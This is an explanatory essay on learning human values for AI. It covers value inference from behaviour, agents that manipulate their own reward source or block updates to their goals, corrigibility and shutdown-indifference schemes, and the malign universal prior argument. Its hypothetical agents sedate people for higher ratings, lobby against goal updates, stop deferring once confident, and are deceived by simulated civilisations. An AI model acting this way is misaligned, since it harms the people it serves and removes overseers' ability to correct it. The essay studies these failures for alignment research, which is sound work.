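This kind of ignorance can lead to large losses. Suppose an AI must choose one of two gifts for Maria and knows only that she values one at 1 and the other at −1. The wrong gift leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. The AI can limit the expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee anything better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a completely ignorant agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

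### Whether the rule escapes

PreDCA's rule rejects two of the three absurd pairs because it assumes the agent is competent. A reward of 0 for everything gives a g of 0. If Maria gets −1 for whatever she does, every policy does at least as well as hers, so g is also 0 and the weight is about 2^-300. The rule also rejects the reverse of the health goal. Almost any random policy would feed her family worse than she does and so score higher on the reversed goal, so g is close to 0. If reversing the goal adds one bit, the original is about 70 trillion times as probable as the reverse.

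The rational pair is another form of the copying goal. Assuming that Maria is competent doesn't exclude it, because she is perfectly competent at doing what she does. The rule excludes it only because a simplicity prior on the random policies keeps the copying goal's net score at about zero, as it did for the cleaning robot. The rule also doesn't have to describe the planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a sensible explanation is long partly because it lists Maria's mistakes, whereas under the rule her mistakes only lower g.

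The rule escapes these particular pairs, but the result still applies to it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which it can't get from observation. People must share some of these already, since they often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. One such assumption is that people are good at getting what they want, and another is the relative weight given to simplicity and competence. If that weight is wrong and the AI decides that Maria values chocolate at tills, nothing she does will correct the mistake.

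Gillen and co-authors say their assumptions are roughly equivalent to some of those in a 2019 study by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn people's biases from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team found significant practical difficulties.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Even when the planner is fixed in advance, more than one goal can explain the same behaviour. Maria may walk to work along the river because she likes the river or because it is the shortest route. She would take the same walk either way, unless a new bridge made another route shorter. A reward function is called partially identifiable when behaviour narrows it down without determining it. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much remains undetermined under the three standard models of behaviour: perfect optimality, noisy rationality, and maximum causal entropy, which is related to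 noisy rationality. They also report earlier work by Cao and colleagues, which showed that combining evidence from several environments reduces the ambiguity. A learner with a full model of Maria can get this evidence without building the bridge, by predicting which route she would take if it existed.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change Maria's preferences, and neither does doubling every reward. But if behaviour can't determine the units, an AI that has to add several inferred functions together must choose the units itself.

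The assumed planner may also be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models as misspecified in most applications. Most of them, for example, assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. Maria might take £100 today over £110 next week but prefer £110 in 53 weeks to £100 in 52. The first choice requires a weekly discount factor below 100/110 ≈ 0.909, and the second requires one above it, so no constant rate fits both. Psychologists often describe such choices with a hyperbolic formula, in which £A after t weeks is worth A/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2, £110 next week is worth £91.67, less than £100 today. When both payments are a year further away, the £110 is worth £9.48 and the £100 is worth £8.77. A learner that assumes a constant rate has to treat one of Maria's choices as noise or infer that she especially values getting money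 this week.

Repeated mistakes are especially misleading for a learner that expects mistakes to be random. If the café lists tea first and Maria usually takes the first item without thinking, each visit makes a learner that assumes she is noisily rational more confident that she prefers tea. The agency test by Orseau, McGill and Legg, which MacDermott and colleagues describe as a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, has the same weakness.

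Small prediction errors matter most for choices that people almost always make. Suppose a model predicts that Maria would save a drowning child rather than her shoes 99.99 per cent of the time. Under noisy rationality, the difference in value is then ln 9,999 ≈ 9.2 units. If the true figure is 99.9 per cent, the difference is 6.9, so a prediction error of less than a tenth of a percentage point inflates the estimated difference by a third.

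Skalse and Abate also derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person may depart from each standard model before the inference goes wrong. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors. Other researchers have built learners around psychological models in which choices depend on a hidden utility function and hidden cognitive limits. These learners inferred preferences from human choices significantly better. But somebody still has to decide which features of the psychological model are limits and which are preferences, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

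### Whether people have a utility function

All these methods look for a utility function, and some human choices don't fit any. The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous example. Many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. If nothing is worth 0, the first preference requires

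0.11 × u(£1 million) > 0.10 × u(£5 million),

and the second requires the opposite.

Gillen and co-authors describe two possibilities. People may be fairly good maximisers of some utility function, in which case inference with a good prior and an accurate model will find a close enough approximation of it. Otherwise, the rule will return a simple function whose best outcomes people would never endorse. This could happen if people are bad at achieving what they would endorse, or good at achieving something they wouldn't. Gillen and co-authors think the first case is more likely but say experiments are needed to settle the question.

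Kosoy defends utility functions more firmly in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She suspects that much research on human irrationality doesn't replicate. She also argues that people who learn about an irrational habit change their behaviour, unless the habit is too minor to be worth the effort. This suggests to her that such habits come from limited computing power or information, from errors that would shrink with more experience, or from noise, rather than from what people want. She would take the objection seriously if someone offered a better alternative, or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve.

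An experiment cited by Armstrong and Mindermann counts against the second argument. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. If people's judgements about their own mistakes depend on which argument they heard last, those judgements can't cleanly separate mistakes from values.

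Preferences can also be partly circular. Suppose Maria prefers a village to a city with strength 4, a city to a farm with strength 1, and a farm to a village with strength 1. Any such pattern can be split in exactly one way into a part that comes from a utility function and a part that is purely circular. Here the circular part has strength 2 at each step. Subtracting it leaves utilities of 2 for the village, 1 for the farm and 0 for the city, so the function ranks the farm above the city even though Maria prefers the city when she compares the two directly. The size of the circular part measures how badly a utility function describes her preferences, but the calculation doesn't show whether she would want the AI to ignore that part.

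Charlie Steiner, who commented on Gillen and co-authors' proposal, thinks the AI should consider this kind of wish. He suggests that the AI use what it has inferred about humans' preferences to choose a model of them that fits how they want to be modelled. If Maria regards the chocolate as a lapse and would want the AI to treat it as one, the AI should prefer a model that does so. The AI would keep its most accurate model of Maria for planning and use a separate one, shaped by her own views, to decide what she values.

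This would give the AI a normative assumption that comes from Maria rather than its designers. Steiner has not formalised it, and says that any formula he wrote now would hide hard problems in its parameters, such as how to compare plans described in different terms. The AI would also need a first guess about Maria's preferences before it could infer how she wants to be modelled, and different guesses might lead to different final models. The order of questions affects how people assess their own values, so the AI would have to decide which of her possible answers to use.

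### Combining utility functions across hypotheses

The rule gives probabilities, so several candidate utility functions usually remain even when the AI is certain which universe it lives in. Kosoy suspects that the AI can choose among them arbitrarily or use some method that avoids risks. An arbitrary choice would be harmless for Maria's shopping, but dangerous if two functions matched on ordinary weeks and differed on the extreme futures that a powerful AI could bring about.

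PreDCA also keeps many hypotheses about the universe, and each may contain a different user or a different account of what she wants. It discards the hypotheses whose precursors look wrong, then has to combine the utility functions from the rest. Kosoy has sketched two ways to do this.

The AI could put the utility functions on a common scale and average them, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. The choice of scale can determine which policy scores highest. Suppose hypothesis A has probability 0.6 and its user's function scores policy X at 0.6 and policy Y at 0.5, while hypothesis B has probability 0.4 and its user's function scores X at 0.1 and Y at 0.9. The weighted averages are 0.40 for X and 0.66 for Y. If the AI first rescales each function so that the better policy scores 1 and the worse one 0, the averages become 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y.

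Alternatively, the hypotheses could vote on policies, with votes in proportion to their prior probability. Votes need only rankings, so the units no longer matter, but three or more policies can beat each other in a circle:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | X, Y, Z |
| B | 0.35 | Y, Z, X |
| C | 0.25 | Z, X, Y |

Policy X beats Y by 65 per cent to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. Kosoy proposes a maximal lottery, a random choice among policies, weighted so that no other policy or lottery can beat it on average. Here it picks X with probability 0.5, Y with probability 0.2 and Z with probability 0.3.

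Voting doesn't account for how much is at stake. If one hypothesis has 51 per cent of the weight and another has 49, the AI follows the first, even if the resulting policy is only slightly better for the user under the first hypothesis and disastrous under the second.

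## What goes wrong if the agent acts before the human's values are settled

A utility function taken from Maria's ratings or behaviour describes what she wants at a particular time. Once the second-stage agent starts to act, it can change what she wants. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether its utility function refers to her preferences before it acted or afterwards.

### Changing the people who give the ratings

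In Hibbard's first formula, people rate the futures they are living in. Write u_d(s, z′) for the rating that person d, with the values she holds at time s, gives to a future z′. If z′ ends at time t, the agent's score is

u(z′) = Σ_d u_d(t, z′) / |D|,

where D is the list of people it serves. Suppose Maria is the only person on the list and the agent has two possible actions:

| Action | Rating by Maria as she would be afterwards | Rating by Maria as she is now |
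|---|---|---|
| Open a clinic | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Put a sedative in the water | 0.95 | 0.1 |

The formula uses the middle column, so the agent chooses the sedative. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator, and illustrates it with an AI that performs brain surgery on the person it was helping. His own 2001 proposal had this flaw. It rewarded AI for the happiness it recognised in people's faces, voices and body language, and he later pointed out that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness.

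A model-based utility function does not prevent this. It helps against delusion boxes because the agent's model records the deception, but the sedated Maria really is content, and an accurate model will show that.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a general framework for such cases, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. In it, a person's reward function R_θ changes with her cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically give an AI incentives to influence θ in questionable ways. In this notation, Hibbard's first formula evaluates the agent using the θ that its own actions produce.

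He repairs this by connecting two copies of the model and replacing u_d(t, z′) with u_d(0, z′), where 0 is the time at which the agent starts. The sedative now scores 0.1, less than the clinic. Nothing the agent does later can change how Maria felt at time 0. The repair still allows the agent to change her. If at time 0 she likes the idea of having learned the piano in the future, piano lessons still score well.

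The agent could also leave Maria alone and create people who are easier to please. If it opened the clinic and added nine people who rated everything at 0.95, the average rating across the population would rise from 0.7 to 0.925. Hibbard prevents this by fixing the list of people at time 0, so new people add nothing to the score.

Killing people who give low ratings would also raise the average if it covered only survivors. Suppose Maria's rating is 0.7 and Tom's is 0.3. The average is 0.5, but it would rise to 0.7 if Tom died and was no longer counted. Hibbard keeps him on the list with a rating of 0, which makes the average 0.35. This rule has no effect while all the ratings come from time 0, when everyone on the list is alive and Tom can rate a future he doesn't live to see. It matters once the agent uses ratings from later dates, but it can then work against what Tom wants. If he is in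 great pain, wants to die and rates his remaining life at 0.05, the agent scores higher by keeping him alive.

PreDCA gets similar protection by requiring the user to be a precursor, an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. Kosoy argues that if the AI modifies people, only the people from before the modification count as precursors. In theory, persuasion doesn't help the AI either. PreDCA identifies Maria with a program that determines how she would respond to anything she might perceive. A clever speech is one more input to that program, so it doesn't change which utility function fits the program best.

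### Why the values can't stay frozen

Hibbard asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He thinks letting the utility function evolve is risky, but less risky than having one that differs greatly from people's values. Fixing the list of people whose values count makes this worse, because someone born the day after the launch counts only if people on the list care about her.

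Freezing also preserves mistakes. Suppose the first stage observed Maria during an epidemic, when she was avoiding visitors, and concluded that she wants to live alone. An agent that never relearns her values will keep her friends away permanently. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three reasons to change an agent's goal: the designers may have specified it wrongly, the agent may have learned it wrongly, or people may come to want something else.

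This is why Hibbard has the second-stage agent keep relearning its model and its utility function, perhaps at every time step. The people on the list would decide by consensus who else counts as human, and could admit newborn children and beings created in some novel way.

An agent that maximises today's utility function has a reason to prevent that function from being updated. Suppose today's function mistakenly gives 0.8 for each year Maria spends alone and 0.3 for each year in which she sees her friends. The update is due in five years, and the agent plans 20 years ahead. If it allows the update, Maria's friends will come back after year five, and the total by today's function will be 5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.3 = 8.5. If it spends the first year disabling the update and scores nothing that year, the total will be 19 × 0.8 = 15.2. The more today's function differs from the corrected one, the more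 the agent gains by blocking the update.

The ordinary planning formulas don't show this incentive because they assume that the agent will make every later choice using its current utility function. An agent that has learned how its own program works can tell that this assumption is false.

Hibbard calls the problem an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and the agent's definition, because the definition includes updates that the utility function gives the agent no reason to want. He also uses the term for other cases, such as an agent that maximises utility under a constraint and can therefore gain by removing it. Taking people off the list after they die would be another example. It wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to kill anyone, but the definition would again include a change that the agent's plans don't take into account.

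He also proves that an ideal agent won't choose to change its own utility function. The proof assumes that the agent has enough computing power to evaluate its options exactly, that the environment affects it only through its observations, and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. This result doesn't apply to the updates in Hibbard's 2012 paper, because they are part of the agent's definition and not something it chooses. The updates therefore happen on schedule, but the agent still has a reason to interfere with the schedule.

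### Learning that the agent can steer

One case of this inconsistency is motivated value selection, in which an agent manipulates the process that gives it its values (Armstrong, 2015, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*). The manipulation can be subtle. The agent could question people when they are tired, phrase its questions in a leading way, or choose whom to ask.

In a deliberately absurd example, Armstrong imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two theories, that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which theory is correct. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected value of ½ × 3 = 1.5.

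Suppose the agent uses its current values to judge what it would do after asking. Half the time it would bake one cake, worth ½, and half the time it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, less than the 1.5 it expects from causing the deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask. Designers can correct this mistake by having the agent judge each outcome by the values it would hold after asking. Asking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

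The corrected agent still misbehaves if it can predict the answer. If it knows the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. To rule this out, Armstrong requires that no action change the expected probability of any utility function, so an agent that expects to become certain that cake is right should already be certain.

Even this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever is easy, cake or death, or one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. It plans to make the easy one, which is worth 1.5 on average. If it learned that the hard one was right, it would make one of that, worth 1. It would therefore rather not learn this, even though cake and death each keep a ½ probability of being right throughout. Armstrong's final condition therefore has to hold given any further fact, such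 as that cakes are easy to make.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, generalise the analysis to any agent that learns a reward function while it pursues one. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

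is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the result towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. A stricter property is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where μ ranges over the possible environments. The environment alone then determines the reward function, and the agent's history only provides evidence about which environment it is in.

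In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives a reward of 1.

| What the child expects | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
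| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the answer is a fact about the world that the child can only discover. If they answer independently, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career. In the riggable case, the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

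Now suppose that asking the mother takes 1 point off the child's reward under either goal. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Judged by either the banker's goal alone or the doctor's alone, the child has given up a point needlessly. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is typical of riggable learning. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would make the best policy give up reward with certainty, by the standard of every reward function the agent might learn.

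Unriggable learning never leads to that kind of sacrifice, but an agent can still manipulate it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to swap the goals but not the colours, so that its goal becomes a win for its opponent. Each goal still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Another theorem shows that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The matching process may need strange reward functions, such as 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

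In one set of experiments, a simulated robot on a grid of 12 squares could collect money, collect a stethoscope or visit a parent to ask which to collect. It lost 0.1 points for each move, and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", meaning the stethoscope, the robot that learned while acting avoided them both and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own standard, which was still undecided because it hadn't asked, but −0.1 by the correct one. A robot that went straight for the stethoscope scored 0.9 by the correct standard.

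That better robot used a counterfactual method, which the paper explains with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence the goal. If they tell it to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write that function itself. If they specify the function that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence the goal.

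Hibbard's frozen values are set before the agent acts, so the agent can't influence them, but his periodic relearning leaves later values open to its influence. A third option is to use the values that people would have developed in a society without the agent, but real people might come to want something quite different. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Avoiding this means working out a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

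### Making the update part of the goal

In his book, Hibbard tries to let human values evolve without the agent resisting the change. One version scores each new moment by the values people held one time step earlier. This scoring rule is a fixed function of the history, even though the values it refers to change, so an ideal agent has no reason to alter it. But the agent can still sedate Maria at one step and collect her high ratings from the next step onwards.

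Hibbard therefore adds a filter. For each action, he values everything that followed it in two ways and takes the difference:

δ_n = (value by the standards people hold at a later time n) − (value by their standards just before the action).

A positive δ_n means that people like the results more than their earlier selves would have. An action that fails the filter gets a value of 0. Hibbard offers three versions of the filter and leaves the choice to the designers. The strictest requires that δ_n is never positive. The others require only that its average isn't positive, or that it doesn't trend upwards. Suppose a reform changes people's standards so that δ_n is −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 at four successive times. The average is −0.025, so the reform passes the average test but fails the other two.

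All three versions catch the sedative, but they would also catch a music teacher who got Maria to love an orchestra that used to bore her, since her ratings rise for the same mathematical reason. Hibbard expects an AI that serves human values to give people better education, and hopes this will bring their values closer together. But his filter would give a value of 0 to education that worked by making people appreciate its results.

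Hibbard's self-modelling agent, which uses this filter, also plans in a new way. A real agent can't calculate its distant future exactly, and the usual formulas can't represent how it would behave with more computing power. Hibbard's agent instead records its past actions and the value that followed each one, learns a program that predicts value from actions, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. The recorded values already reflect changes in people's standards, so the program learns the updating procedure too. Hibbard concludes that nothing in the agent's definition now conflicts with the actions it would choose.

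He doesn't prove that the agent will keep to its design. The agent only approximates the best action, and other agents could damage or alter it. He suggests excluding any action that directly edits the agent's program, but admits that indirect routes, such as building another machine to do the editing, are too subtle for a simple filter to catch. The agent's predictions are also limited by its record. If it has never tried to block an update, it has to estimate the value of blocking one from other experience.

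### Compensating the agent

Designers could instead leave the updates to people and make sure that the agent neither gains nor loses by them. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, does this with two reward functions. The "payload" function states the current goal, and authorised people can upload a new one at a terminal. The "container" function never changes. It pays whatever the current payload function pays, and when people replace payload p with payload i, it adds a balancing term

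V_p − V_i,

where V_p is the value the agent could have expected if p had stayed in force for ever, and V_i is the same for i. This builds on the "indifferent" agent that Armstrong described in 2015.

Holtman's toy example is a car factory that runs for 25 time steps. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people upload a function under which a petrol car is worth −2, unless the agent has lobbied them to delay the update. At each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, 10 electric cars, or 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources for lobbying.

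We ignore discounting and assume each round of lobbying delays the update by one step. Without the balancing term, an agent that never lobbies earns 6 × 20 + 19 × 10 = 310, while one that lobbies 19 times never faces the update and earns 6 × 20 + 19 × 18 = 462. With the balancing term, the agent that accepts the update after six steps receives an extra 380 − 190 = 190. This brings its total to 500, exactly what it would have earned if petrol cars had stayed in favour throughout. Each round of lobbying now only lowers its total by 2 points, so it doesn't lobby.

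Holtman proves that such an agent always acts as if its current payload function will never change. This removes the motive for lobbying, but it also means that the agent doesn't prepare for a change. It might scrap the machines for making electric cars, or take the terminal apart for spare parts. It is also indifferent to who controls the terminal, so it has no particular reason to keep an impostor away. And if people change their minds again and go back to petrol cars, it won't interfere. Holtman intends this, because he wants to keep people in control.

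Hibbard's relearned utility functions could serve as payloads. The balancing term would then cancel anything the agent gained by steering Maria towards values that are easier to satisfy. The agent might still change her values by accident, for example by advertising petrol cars to boost sales.

Hudson argues that the balancing term has problems when the agent's world model includes the agent itself, and proposes a different way to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it has no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through the proper channel. The designers first let the agent refuse any update without penalty. They then score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused, whether or not it does refuse, and add a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses, and doesn't plan for later scores.

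Suppose a robot must cross a room where somebody may ask it to shut down. Its original goal gives 10 points for crossing directly and refusing, 8 for a detour that disables the request, and 5 for crossing directly and accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, crossing directly and accepting scores 10.1, while the detour scores at most 8.1. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal without making the agent worse at its task, and has tested it in small grid worlds and through the instructions given to language models. The method discourages only ways of preventing updates that lower the agent's score, so designers have to make sure that all of them do.

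### The claim about extinction

In 2012, Hibbard claimed that his second-stage agent would never cause human extinction as a side effect. This claim depends on people rating extinction close to 0, and Hibbard admitted at the time that he had no proof that the agent would avoid all unintended behaviour.

His argument works when outcomes are certain, but real plans involve risk. Suppose one plan guarantees a future that everybody rates at 0.5. Another leads to extinction, which counts as 0, with probability p, and otherwise to a future that everybody rates at 0.9. The agent prefers the risky plan whenever 0.9 × (1 − p) exceeds 0.5, so it will accept up to a 44 per cent risk of extinction. If it first applies the curve f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 to the ratings, which favours people with low ratings, it will still accept a risk of up to about 34 per cent.

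Most people would be horrified by such a gamble, but they can't rate any future below 0. They could rule the gamble out only by rating every tolerable future very close to 1, and nobody who is asked how good a future looks would think to do that. The claim also holds only if the agent knows which actions are dangerous. The agent relies on a single environment model, and if that model omits how an experiment could start an epidemic, the agent will treat the experiment as safe.

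### When the agent stops deferring

Errors like these would do less harm if people could stop the agent when they noticed one. Hudson describes a 2017 result, the Off-Switch Game, in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is trying to serve a person and is unsure what she wants. The agent treats her request to shut down as evidence that stopping is best, though this can fail when she has only part of the relevant information.

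As with Dewey's value learner, whether the agent consults the human depends on how uncertain it is about her values. Suppose a plan is worth 1 to Maria if the agent has understood her and −1 if it hasn't. Waiting for her verdict subtracts 0.05 from the outcome's value, and she will approve the plan only if it is good. If the agent is 80 per cent confident that it has understood her, acting at once is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.75, so it waits. At 99 per cent, acting at once is worth 0.98 and waiting is worth 0.94, so it acts. It stops consulting her once its confidence passes 95 per cent, whether or not that confidence is justified.

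According to Kosoy, one weakness of PreDCA is that once the AI is confident enough that it has identified its precursors correctly, it will defer to the user only as far as its inferred utility function requires. This is harmless if the inference is right, but if the AI has wrongly concluded that Maria values chocolate at the till, it may treat her objections as another of her mistakes. Kosoy suggests that powerful tools for inspecting what an AI has learned would reduce the danger. She also hopes to combine PreDCA with her "Hippocratic principle", which is meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes caused by ignorance. She is less sure that deference is the right target, because she thinks nobody has specified corrigibility well enough to say what solving it would involve.

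Soto thinks Kosoy sees some lock-in of values as inevitable and is looking for the best available kind. Soto accepts that the lock-in needn't be narrow, since a user who wants later generations to make their own decisions has a utility function that includes this wish. But he still expects the AI to permanently shape the future, because it would take its goal from messy patterns in one period's behaviour rather than from a small set of well-understood values.

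## Malign hypotheses and forged humans

An AI can infer values without error and still serve the wrong agent if the hypothesis it believes puts somebody else in the user's place. In 2016, Christiano argued that the universal prior might favour hypotheses of this sort, because some short programs contain intelligent beings who could gain influence by making their program predict well. Critics have found many places where the argument might fail, but Kosoy built PreDCA partly as a defence against such hypotheses.

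### Predictions by way of another universe

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument using the task of predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and her room. Another could simulate our universe from its beginning and then pick out her keyboard. A third could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and write down what she types. The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so the huge amount of computing the last two need does not count against them.

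Xu uses a made-up programming language to show that the shortest program may be an indirect one, such as one that simulates a second universe. In this language, a programmer has to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. If the language also has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code, the shortest way to write almost any long program is to quote it and use that command. The program then loses any safety feature that the language added to ordinary code.

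According to the argument, a universe with simple laws, such as a large grid running Conway's Game of Life, takes few bits to describe, and intelligent life may evolve in it. The inhabitants learn that their universe is a short program. They realise that anyone who uses the universal prior gives that program some weight, and that they can influence the person's predictions by controlling whatever part of their universe the program outputs. So they simulate worlds in which somebody is about to use the prior for an important decision, and they output what that person has observed. Their program predicts correctly and so keeps its weight, which lets them mislead the person by outputting something false at the decisive moment.

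Kosoy described one such lie to Filan. The inhabitants predict that something wonderful will happen if the AI replaces itself with a program of their choosing, and something horrible if it doesn't. Once the AI complies, the wonderful thing fails to happen and the hypothesis is refuted, but the new program is already running. Filan pointed out a version that is never refuted. If the hypothesis predicts disaster whenever the AI departs from a certain policy, an AI that believes it will never depart from the policy, and so will never test the prediction.

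### Counting the bits

The weight of such a program depends on its length. Xu estimates that encoding the Game of Life, together with a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading out the result, takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The table compares two programs that predict the images from an AI's camera. Most of its figures, apart from the 128 bits, are invented.

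| What the program must specify | Direct | By way of another universe |
|---|---|---|
| The other universe and its output | 0 | 128 |
| That its inhabitants attempt this | 0 | 10 |
| Our universe's laws and starting state | 400 | 400 |
| The camera's place in our universe | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 700 | 598 |

The 10 bits correspond to a one in a thousand chance that a civilisation would bother, a figure Christiano used as an example. The inhabitants would divide their efforts among many worlds, so singling out ours takes about as many bits for them as for the direct program.

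The inhabitants need fewer bits to locate the camera. The direct program must pick it out from every place in the universe, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust, while the inhabitants consider only places where someone uses the universal prior to make a decision. Suppose this restriction saves 200 bits. Xu guesses that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which saves another 10. The universal prior also has many versions, one for each programming language, and the inhabitants can concentrate on worlds whose version gives their own universe an especially short description. Xu thinks this might be between one world in a million and one in a billion. The table uses one in a billion, which saves 30 bits.

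The detour is then 102 bits shorter than the direct program, so it has 2^102, or about 5 × 10^30, times the weight. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy also used a lead of about a hundred bits as an example. But nobody knows how many bits restricting the search to decision-makers would save, and if it saved only 50, the detour would take 748 bits and its weight would be negligible.

The saving exists because the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that anybody is using it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he had long dismissed the argument because he thought the prior was a sound standard of reasoning, so if it gave serious weight to a simulation, we should too. He changed his mind when he saw that Solomonoff induction doesn't include the assumption that it is running on a computer. We take for granted that a predictor would be inside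 a machine and not inside a star, but under the universal prior, specifying that fact takes extra bits.

Wei Dai, whose reply Wyeth quotes, suggested a version in which both universes have the same laws. A civilisation simulates our world a trillion times, and each copy has about as much weight as the original, so together the copies would have an advantage of about 40 bits. Wyeth doesn't accept that a trillion simulations multiply a civilisation's weight by a trillion. If a program has to specify one copy out of a trillion, that alone can take 40 bits, which would cancel the advantage.

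### Objections and replies

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for years and then give deliberately false predictions without containing an extra instruction for when to switch. The program only describes a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe work out the deception as a strategy for themselves. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program would need the extra instruction and would therefore be longer than an honest one.

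Xu argues that civilisations pushing the AI in different directions may not cancel one another out, because a hypothesis's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe may dominate, and because few civilisations would care about any given decision. If a hundred did have equal influence, each could try to steer the AI with a probability of 1 per cent and get a hundredth of the benefit on average.

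nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raised a harder problem. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings who live inside programs can't use it or simulate anybody who does. The argument therefore requires that understanding the prior well enough to manipulate it takes much less computing than using it. A reply to nostalgebraist answered that gaps like this are common, since a problem usually has many algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency. Anyone who knows the formula can add up the whole numbers from one to a trillion in a moment, while a computer that adds them one by one needs a trillion steps. Whether a similar shortcut exists for the universal prior is unknown. But any real AI would use a computable approximation, and nothing in principle stops other beings from simulating that.

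The inhabitants also can't see which part of their universe the program outputs, and they never find out whether an attempt succeeded. A critic could say that they do no better than chance. Christiano replies that the direct program depends on luck too, because very few rules for reading out a universe return the images from one particular camera. He thinks a civilisation that builds signals for many likely rules at once would match far more rules.

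John Wentworth, reviewing Xu's essay, objected that Solomonoff induction is guaranteed, given enough data, to predict as well as any computable predictor in any computable world, so agents in the prior can't keep lying without losing their weight. This guarantee fails when the world contains the predictor itself or reacts to its predictions, so Wentworth concluded that the danger comes largely from the situation in which people use the prior. Christiano replied that the agents can behave honestly except on important decisions where nobody gets feedback in time.

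If the true program takes 700 bits, the universal mixture's total expected squared error over all time is at most ln(2^700) ≈ 485. This supports Christiano, because a bound that allows hundreds of errors doesn't rule out a fatal one.

Changing the prior might help. A speed prior also penalises running time, which counts heavily against programs that must run until life evolves inside them. Xu cites an argument by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that even this may not be enough. A fast program may work by searching briefly for another program and running whatever it finds, and a longer search for something equally fast would take more time than it saved. Xu also suggests choosing the version of the prior at random, using precise historical data that other civilisations would need a lot of computation to simulate. This would remove the 30 bits they gain in the table by targeting particular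 versions, but they would still lead by 72 bits.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay argued that a sensible agent could refuse to be influenced. Simulators who knew it would ignore them would then have no reason to simulate it. Another commenter replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can adopt this policy, and that a malign hypothesis would seem to the agent like any other belief about the world.

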